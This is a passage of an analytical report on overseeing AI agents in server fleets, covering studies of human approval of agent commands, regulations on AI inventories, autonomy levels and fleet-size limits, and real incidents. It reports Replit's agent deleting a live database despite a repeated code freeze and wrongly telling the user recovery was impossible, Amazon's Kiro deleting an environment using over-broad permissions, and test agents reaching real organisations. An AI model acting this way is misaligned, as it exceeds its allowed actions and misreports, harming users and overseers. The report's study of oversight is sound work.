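The third premise, that stricter controls reduce harm, is weakest where the control is a person's approval. Research on how automation affects people's attention long predates AI agents. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It examined how well people and machines performed routine work, how well people coped when the automation failed, how heavy their workload was, and how well they understood the situation.

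More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse with failures. These losses seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and helped to choose an action. An L1 agent that recommends a repair already helps to choose an action, so these losses may begin well before an agent can change anything.

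Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Running a fleet of servers is complex work, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. Newer studies with AI agents are closer to the task of approving an agent's requests, but none involves fleet engineers.

In the largest test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code and approved the agent's commands along the way. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

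The checker blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the checker had allowed. Using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent, so adding human approval to the checker would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic sells Claude Code. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not hurt them, so an engineer responsible for a live fleet would probably be more careful. The checker may also do less well outside this test. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

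Yan found better results with a different task. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. The comparison with Anthropic's test is loose, because a user might welcome some of Yan's extra actions, such as a call to confirm a flight.

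In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46 per cent of the time. A third group wrote standing rules that could allow a kind of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve every action. Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

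Users approve actions poorly partly because prompts often contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt displayed a command without its effect on the files. These reports cover only cases of harm, so they do not show how often approval works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

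Better prompts may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Asking for approval less often seems more promising. Suppose agents make 100 requests a day, of which 5 are bad. If an engineer reviews all 100 and catches a fifth of the bad ones, she stops one. If software selects 10 requests that include 4 of the 5 bad ones, and she has time to catch 90 per cent of those, she stops between three and four. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and reaches the same conclusion, but does not test real people. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans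 it presents, which may mean that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

Suppliers are starting to match controls to the risk of a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

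A second approver helps less than an operator might expect. If two people each independently caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, together they would catch about 25 per cent, and fewer if each relied on the other. Agent D's approvers should do better because they see one request a month and have a dry run to study. Even so, the release to one cell an hour and the automatic stop probably protect the fleet more than the second approver does.

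The operator can measure how well its own approvers work. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. For agent C, the operator could mix 20 fake proposals for harmful drains into the real ones and ensure that the control plane never carries them out. Suppose engineers reject 6 of the 20. Their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent, which is too low to rely on. If agent C proposes 600 drains a month and 2 per cent are wrong, about 8 of the 12 bad drains would get past an engineer who catches 30 per cent. The operator should then set agent C's other controls as if it were at L3, which in the matrix means the strict ones.

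## Public rules that use inventories, levels and fleet size

The invented operator wrote its own matrix and can change it at any time, but it has less choice about public rules. Some of these rules impose duties tied to a list of AI systems, a level of automation or the number of machines in a fleet. Authorities wrote several of them for banks, cars or drones, so not all of them apply to software agents, and some are only advice.

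| Rule | What it uses | Does it reach software agents? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Inventory | Yes | No |
| US federal AI inventories | Inventory | Yes, if an agency uses them | Yes, on most federal agencies |
| US guidance on bank models | Size and importance of the model's use | No | No |
| Singapore's AI guidelines for finance | Inventory, and autonomy as one risk factor | Yes | As supervisory expectations, from October 2027 |
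| US crash-reporting order | Automation level | No | Yes, on the companies it names |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Risk, including autonomy | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Use | Yes, depending on the use | Yes |
| US Part 108 drone rules | Type of operation and fleet size | No | Not yet |
| California's permits for driverless cars | Conditions on a permit, including fleet size | No | Yes, on permit holders |

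### Inventories

The US standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Under item GOVERN 1.6, organisations should have a way to keep an inventory of their AI systems, with resources that match their risk priorities. Agents are AI systems, so the item applies to all four of the invented operator's agents. It does not prescribe any fields, so a spreadsheet with four names might satisfy the wording as well as the full entry for agent C would. Under the next item, GOVERN 1.7, organisations should have safe ways to retire AI systems. An engineer needs more than a list of names to do this, including which credential to withdraw.

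US federal agencies have a firmer duty to list their AI use cases. A 2020 executive order introduced the requirement, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires most agencies to update the list at least once a year and publish it, with exceptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. AI agents belong on the list like any other AI. Private companies don't have to keep such a list.

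An inventory organized by use case is poorly suited to controlling a fleet. An agency that used agents B and C to keep its servers running might list them as one use case, although B acts alone and C waits for approval. GAO's audits also showed that many agencies struggled to fill in the entries they had.

The closest precedent for an agent registry seems to be the model inventory that US regulators told banks to keep in their 2011 guidance on model risk, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The inventory was to cover models that a bank used, was developing or had recently retired, and to record each model's purpose, the restrictions on its use, the people responsible and the dates of its tests. Three US regulators rescinded SR 11-7, along with other guidance, on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

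The replacement guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because regulators consider both novel and rapidly changing, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still object when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*.

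If a bank ran the invented fleet, a program that predicts each region's load with statistics would be a "model" under the new guidance, because it turns data into quantitative estimates. The guidance would not cover agent C, which reads the prediction and drains a cell. Nor would it cover a version of agent B that restarts servers by fixed rules, since the guidance excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. If the bank listed only what the guidance covers, its inventory would include the forecasting program but omit everything that can change a server.

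This gap may close, because the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. They had not yet issued the request when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Each institution should keep an inventory of its AI uses. Its contents include the approved modes of use, the training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). For each use, the institution should also assess the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy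 the system has, and then apply controls that match the risk.

Basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential data, are enough where poor performance would do no material harm. MAS's examples of such uses include proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes. Agent A also writes summaries, but it is harder to classify because a misleading summary during an outage could send an engineer to the wrong system while customers cannot pay. A bank should therefore not assume that basic policies are enough for Agent A.

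MAS expects institutions to have their oversight, inventory and risk assessments ready by 7 October 2027, and their testing, monitoring and other controls a year later. This order makes sense because a bank cannot choose controls for an agent it has not found, but it also means that an agent could be listed in the inventory for a year before MAS expects the full controls.

The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) describes the guidelines as supervisory expectations. Breaching one is not an offence in itself, but MAS may take the breach into account when it assesses an institution's risk. The guidelines also cover bought software, so a bank that cannot reduce the risk of a supplier's AI to a level it accepts should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank can do this quickly only if its inventory shows where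 the supplier's agents run and which accounts they use.

MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, has already indicated the likely subjects. He says agents need controls on authority, permissions, identity, accountability and governance (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). Agent C's sample entry has fields for most of these. Chia also wants agents to stay within an institution's risk limits, which for a bank's servers could include a limit on how many cells may be out of service.

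### Duties that depend on autonomy

The clearest public use of automation levels is in US crash reporting. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered named carmakers and operators to report certain crashes, with requirements that depend on the car's level under the SAE driving standard. For level 2 systems, which a driver supervises constantly, companies must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. For levels 3 to 5, they must also report some crashes that only damage property. The order does not cover cars at levels 0 and 1. NHTSA kept the difference between level 2 and the higher levels when it amended the order in June 2025.

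A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this window, a crash would be attributed only to the driver if the system handed back control a moment before impact. A server operator could use a similar window for agents. If agent C starts a drain, runs into trouble and calls an engineer who makes a mistake a minute later, the incident record should still name the agent. The window would need to be longer than 30 seconds, since a drain can cause an overload many minutes after it starts.

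The order also shows a risk of tying duties to levels. A carmaker that designs and describes its system as level 2 has less to report than one that offers a similar system at level 3. If an operator investigated every failure by an L3 agent but only major failures by L2 agents, its teams would have a similar reason to keep a token approval step, to keep their agents at L2. The operator can avoid this by basing the reporting duty on the damage and recording the level as one of the facts.

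In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a separate, voluntary framework for agents in any industry. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools, and to set checkpoints where a human must approve. Computer Weekly reports that IMDA also warns about unauthorised or mistaken actions and about people's tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well in the past, which are familiar concerns in fleet operations.

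According to one vendor's web page, this framework has a five-tier autonomy scale. The claim is unconfirmed, so an operator should not write "Singapore level 3" in its registry unless it finds that level in IMDA's own text.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), published the same month, proposed six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, so someone could mistake the scale for an official one, but it has no legal force. He presented it as an invitation to discussion and was unsure whether it was worth developing.

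Reavis's draft does improve on Google's scale in one respect, by separating two kinds of approval that Google puts together at L2. At Level 1 a human approves each action, and at Level 2 a human approves a whole plan, which the agent then carries out alone. Agent C would be at Level 1 and agent D, with its 40-step plan, at Level 2. At Level 3 the agent decides for itself within fixed boundaries, and at Level 4 people mainly watch for anomalies. Reavis considers Level 5, at which an agent can set its own goals, unsuitable for companies today.

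He would also make approval depend on the level. The business owner alone could approve a Level 1 system, while Level 3 might need a review board and Level 4 an executive who accepts the risk in writing. Higher-level systems would also be reviewed more often, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4.

Under this rule, agent D would need approval from a manager and the security team, and agent B, which restarts at most 20 servers, might have to go before the board. Reavis recognises the problem and argues that autonomy alone does not determine risk. Another of his organisation's methods scores a system on its autonomy, criticality, access permissions and "impact radius", which is close to fleet-impact scope. He leaves open how an auditor would verify that a system operates at its claimed level.

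The EU AI Act mentions "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system, but it classifies systems mainly by use, not by autonomy level. It prohibits some uses, places strict duties on a list of high-risk ones, requires disclosure for others and does not regulate most of the rest. An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk even if a human makes every decision. The act is legally binding on companies, although its duties start on different dates.

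For server fleets, the relevant entry on the high-risk list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The act's introductory text gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. Agent C does not directly protect either when it moves traffic between cells, so it is probably outside the category, as is agent D. An alarm controller for one building could therefore face stricter duties than an agent that can change 40,000 servers.

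This is reasonable for a law about people's safety and rights, because a fire is more likely to kill someone than a slow website is. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. But an operator cannot treat "not high-risk under the AI Act" as evidence that an agent has a small scope.

### Limits on fleet size

Drone rules come closer to addressing fleet-impact scope. In the United States, a company generally needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. A pipeline operator may have to manage 20 waivers to keep its inspections going, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, that would replace these waivers with two standard approvals.

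The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would create a permit for lower-risk, limited-scale work and a certificate for larger or more complex operations, which the FAA would examine more thoroughly. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* lists size, weight, speed and the number of aircraft as reasons an operation might need a certificate. The proposal would also divide flights over people into five categories by population density.

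The proposal's limit on fleet size depends on the work. A permit would allow up to 100 active aircraft for package delivery but 25 for aerial surveying. *Part 108*, by the surveying company Woolpert, explains that the surveying limit would still be 25 under a certificate. A certificate would let a surveyor fly heavier aircraft, up to 1,320 pounds, over more densely populated areas, but it would also require security checks on staff, limits on working hours and compulsory rest.

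These rules are not yet in force, and the numbers could change. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gave 2 April 2026 as the deadline for a final rule under a presidential order. The FAA missed that deadline and sent its final text to the White House for review on 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the contents were not public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still under way on 3 December.

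Part 108 is still a proposal, but it shows how a regulator can combine a limit on fleet size with other criteria. The limit applies to the operator's whole fleet, so a company cannot avoid it by giving each pilot 25 aircraft. The proposal also uses weight and population density to account for how much harm each aircraft could do. Similarly, agent C's entry needs both the number of servers it could affect and a note of what those servers do.

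A limit on each operator's aircraft gives less protection against a fault that many fleets share. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes a companion proposal, Part 146, under which the FAA would oversee companies that supply automated data services to drone operators. If ten surveyors with 25 aircraft each relied on one supplier, bad data could affect 250 aircraft while every surveyor stayed within its limit. The operator's ten draining agents have the same weakness when they all respond to one false alert.

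California has sought to limit the fleet size of a company already in operation. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend them. In August 2023, after several crashes in San Francisco, the DMV asked the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

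[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above should read: "In October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits."]

Halving the fleet roughly halved the number of chances for a crash, but the remaining cars ran the same software. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. Reducing a fleet therefore allows time to find a fault but does not fix it. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would add more options short of suspension, including limits on fleet size and on where, how fast and in what weather the vehicles may drive.

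### Counting agents instead of machines

If a regulator or executive copied these rules by limiting a company to 25 agents, the limit would not restrict how much those agents could change. The invented operator would comply because it has four agents, even though agent D alone can change every server. A company with 100 copies of agent A would break the limit, although none of them can change anything.

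Suppose the limit applied only to agents that can make changes. If the operator ran 25 copies of agent C and the control plane allowed each copy one drain, 20 copies could drain the entire fleet. A drone can harm only what is near it, so 25 drones can cause trouble in about 25 places at a time. An agent's reach depends on its permissions and the control plane's limits, not on how many agents the operator runs.

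Copying also removes the delay that makes a fleet limit useful. A surveyor that wants another 20 drones has to buy them, maintain them and find people to supervise them. This takes long enough for the surveyor, and perhaps the FAA, to see how the first few perform. An engineer can start 20 more copies of agent C with one command and shut them down before the next inspection. If the copies share a credential, the registry may show one entry throughout.

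Cutting the number of agents also has a different effect from cutting the number of robotaxis. Half as many robotaxis can drive only about half as many trips, but if the operator suspended five of ten copies of agent C, the other five could take over their drains and put just as many cells out of service.

A drone is more like a server that an agent can change than like the agent itself, so a shared limit on drains is closer to the FAA's rule than a limit on the number of agents. The operator could raise the shared limit in stages, from one cell to two and then to one per region, checking the results before each increase.

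A public authority would find such a limit harder to enforce than a limit on drones. Inspectors can count aircraft in a hangar, but they would need access to the operator's control plane and logs to confirm that a third drain fails. The authority would also have to set a different number for each company, because two thousand servers are 5 per cent of the invented fleet but could be the whole of a smaller company's.

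## Incidents tested against the classification

The operator and its failures are invented, so they cannot show whether a registry, autonomy levels and scope classes would help a real organisation. Five real incidents between July 2025 and March 2026 left enough evidence to test this. On Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent, the agent deleted a customer's live database. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a service interruption at AWS, according to press reports. Conventional automation brought down DynamoDB, one of AWS's database services. Robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco and in Wuhan.

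Only the first two incidents involve agents in the sense used here. The table gives autonomy levels on Google's scale. Automation that isn't an agent gets the level an agent would have with the same amount of human involvement. "Not established" means the published accounts don't settle the point.

| Question | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | DynamoDB, October 2025 | Waymo, December 2025 | Apollo Go, March 2026 |
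|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the operator know of the system? | Yes | Its engineers did; a central record is not established | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At what level did it act? | At least L3 | At least L3, according to unnamed staff | L3 | L3, but L2 when a car asked for help | L3 while driving |
| What scope did people assume? | A development database | Less than the engineer's role allowed | One region, judging by the design | One car at a time, judging by the design | Not established |
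| What was the real scope? | The live database | At least one service in one region | One region, with some effects in all regions | Every car in the area of the power cut | At least 100 cars |
| Which control would probably have changed the outcome? | Separate databases | A narrower role | A second check just before the change | An alarm on requests for help | Not established |
| Would a registry have exposed the problem? | Only with a test of the agent's access | Possibly | No | No | Not established |

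The scopes in the table are minimums, because an incident shows only how much one failure affected. Kiro interrupted one service, but Amazon has not published what else Kiro could have deleted with the engineer's role.

### A code freeze that existed only in the prompt

The Replit customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to Fortune (2025), he was documenting an experiment with the agent in social media posts. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database of executive records and company profiles. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the number at 1,206 executive records and over 1,196 company profiles.

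Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. He was trying to lower the agent to L1, but the freeze existed only in the text he typed, and the agent could still run commands that changed or deleted data. SaaStr adds that nobody could have enforced a true freeze on Replit's platform at the time.

He was also wrong about scope. He thought the trial and live versions of his app used different databases, but they shared one. This is a risk with bought agents, because the supplier decides how to connect the agent and the customer may never see how it is done.

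Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduced, calling it "Unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones that weekend. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. Of all the controls in the table, this one is the most likely to have prevented the harm, because an agent that can open only the development database cannot delete the live one. It does not enforce a code freeze, and SaaStr doubts that the planning-only mode Replit also announced would do so either.

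Lemkin got his data back, although the agent had told him that this was impossible. The lasting loss was much smaller than the deletion only because he did not rely on the agent's answer. An operator should take recovery instructions from a procedure that engineers have rehearsed, never from the agent that caused the damage.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's side, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page describes the deletion only as reported. Masad's post is good evidence for the main point, that an agent doing development work could reach live data.

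### Two accounts of the Kiro interruption

GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* compares Amazon's and the Financial Times' conflicting accounts of an incident involving Kiro. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. A senior employee also said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

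Amazon's *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* again attributes the event to misconfigured access controls. It adds that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. A spokesperson called the event "brief" in a statement to CRN, the trade publication that ran *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

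The two versions conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because Amazon did not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. In a statement quoted by The Stack, the company said the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". That answers the question about scope, since someone at Amazon had assumed the role could reach less than it did.

Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It is right about scope, which depends on the credential, not its holder, but less convincing about the autonomy level. An engineer fixing a minor bug would probably have seen that deleting the whole environment was out of proportion, and an approval step would have given her a chance to refuse. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that she might still have approved it.

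The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that before the incident, the tools had an operator's permissions and no colleague had to review their changes. Amazon has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague reviews the access once, Kiro can still act at L3 afterwards, whereas a review of every change would put it at L2. Giving Kiro a narrower role would help under either kind of review.

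The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon denies that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in another part of the company. Too little information is public to classify the incident.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site also suffered several serious outages in one week. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company called a mandatory meeting about them. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says internal documents linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the outages directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause of that outage was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code.

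If that information came from a read-only assistant, a registry would have listed the assistant as S0. Fleet-impact scope measures what an agent can change, so it doesn't cover harm to the fleet caused by a person following the agent's advice.

### How a regional failure spread at AWS

The DynamoDB outage involved no AI, but it has a much fuller published account than either of the two agent incidents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation that maintains DNS records, which tell programs the network address of a service. One program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan for spreading traffic over load balancers. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, run independently and apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

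On the night of 19 October 2025 this arrangement failed in four steps:

1. One enactor met unusual delays while it was applying a plan.
2. The planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age at the start, but by now the result of that check was out of date.
4. The second enactor ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the automation unable to apply any further plan.

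From 11:48 p.m., programs in the region could not open new connections to DynamoDB. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the event did not end until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours later. This was partly because the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its "leases", the records showing that it was in charge of each server. It tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted selected parts of the system.

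The load balancers then made the outage worse. AWS's automation put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so their health checks alternated between failing and passing. Each failure took capacity out of service, even when the machines were healthy. Agent C would do similar damage if it drained cells because of false alerts. Engineers disabled the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m., and AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, which will restrict the scope of the damage even when the checks are wrong.

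AWS writes one plan per region, which suggests that its designers expected a fault to stay within a region. Most of the damage stayed within one region, but for about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift relied on a login service in the failed region. The automation therefore belongs in S4 by location.

A registry entry would not have revealed the fault, because AWS knew about both programs and had given them permissions they needed. The missing control was a second check of the plan's age at the moment of the change, or a rule against deleting a plan in use. Agent C needs the same second check if time passes between an engineer's approval and the drain.

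The illustrative matrix would bar an L3 agent with this scope, which seems unworkable here. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS changes them frequently to add capacity and route around broken hardware. A fixed limit on what one update may do, such as a rule that it can never leave the record empty, is more practical than having a human approve each update. An operator that can't avoid a large scope has to put more of its effort into such limits.

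The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticises AWS's summary for not explaining why the recovery took so long. The summary covers what blocked each service, but not why the engineers needed so much time.

### Robotaxis that waited for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed and waits for their answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars.

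On Google's scale, a car that stops to ask for help drops from L3 to L2. As with agents on servers, this works only while people can keep up with the requests. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 500 requests an hour, no car waits long, but at 900, 300 cars are waiting after the first hour and the last in the queue will wait 30 minutes. The real queue also failed because requests arrived faster than people could answer them.

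Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Requests rose well above usual at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they needed outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

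Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The company counted stops, not cars, so it is unclear how many of the 829 cars got stuck. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports on a city hearing where a fire department official described a Waymo car encroaching on an emergency scene.

Each car's scope was small, but all the cars depended on the same group of people to answer their requests. An operator that lists every car or agent with a scope of one machine will miss a shared dependency like this. The registry should therefore record who answers an agent's requests for help and how many requests those people can handle at once.

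Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in these requests. An alarm would have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, but it would not have cleared the streets at once, because cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark junctions. The company can now also tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so fewer of them need to send requests. A single message therefore raises the autonomy of many cars in a situation where they used to request confirmation. A mistaken message could affect all of them, so the message needs its own approval and limit.

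Much less is known about the failure in Wuhan. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads. Nobody was hurt, and the police suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved, and the cause was still under investigation when Reuters (2026) reported it the next day.

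So many simultaneous stops point to a shared cause, but "system failure" could mean a bad update, a lost connection or a fault in a central server. Staged updates would help only with the first. China nevertheless stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles after the incident (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*).

### Which failures a registry would have exposed

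A plain list of names would probably not have prevented any of the five incidents, because in each case the people running the system knew that it existed. The two agent incidents were failures of permissions. Lemkin was wrong about what Replit's agent could reach, and Amazon's engineers were wrong about what Kiro could reach.

A registry can expose this kind of error if it records the basis for each agent's scope and someone tests that basis. At SaaStr, a reviewer could have added a harmless record to the trial version of the app and looked for it in the live one. At Amazon, comparing registry entries with credentials might have revealed the error, because Kiro was acting with an engineer's permissions. Filling in a registry form does not automatically trigger either check. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had reached real organisations, so their recorded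 scope also differed from their real reach.

The DynamoDB and Waymo incidents belong in a different group because the systems involved were known and needed the permissions they had. The enactors had to be able to change DNS records, and the cars had to be able to stop. The DynamoDB failure came from the timing of two programs, and the Waymo failure came from a shortage of people to answer questions. AWS and Waymo could have learned from a scope estimate that a fault in either system might spread widely, which is a reason to look for shared limits and dependencies, but they could not have used it to identify the fault.

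### What case reports cannot show

None of these incidents involved an unknown agent, but this is weak evidence that such agents are harmless. If an unregistered agent deletes a database using an engineer's credential, the company may record the incident as human error. The incidents that a registry is best at exposing are therefore the least likely to be publicly reported as agent incidents.

Companies also decide much of what becomes public. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event broadly and significantly affects customers. The Kiro interruption would hardly qualify, and outsiders know of it because employees spoke to a newspaper. Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released its count of stops three weeks later but reserved the right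 to keep similar figures confidential in future.

A complete list of failures would still not give a failure rate, because a rate also requires the number of times nothing went wrong. Waymo's data come closest to giving a rate. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut, so there were at most about 23 long stops per 100 crossings. The true figure for stops at dark lights is lower, since some stops had nothing to do with the lights, and it covers only one extraordinary day. There is no comparable figure for Replit's agent or Kiro, and news coverage of a deletion doesn't show whether deletions happen once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million.

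The controls in the table were also chosen with hindsight. It is easy to name a rule that would have blocked a damaging command once you know which command it was. The same rule might block useful work on every other day, and incident reports do not cover those days. If Waymo had suspended service at the first dark traffic light, around noon, it would have avoided many of the stops, but it would also have stranded passengers during the hours when its cars were operating well.

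Comparing an operator's failures before and after it introduced a registry or autonomy levels would be better evidence. Replit, Amazon and Waymo all describe changes they made after their incidents, but without comparing failures before and after. Such a comparison would have to count the agents' actions as well as their failures, because a company that runs twice as many agents may have more incidents even if each agent has become safer. It would also need more incidents than most operators have in a year. Suppose the invented operator had six incidents in the year before it introduced its registry and three in the year after, with the same number of actions in both. If the registry had made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable about a quarter of the time.
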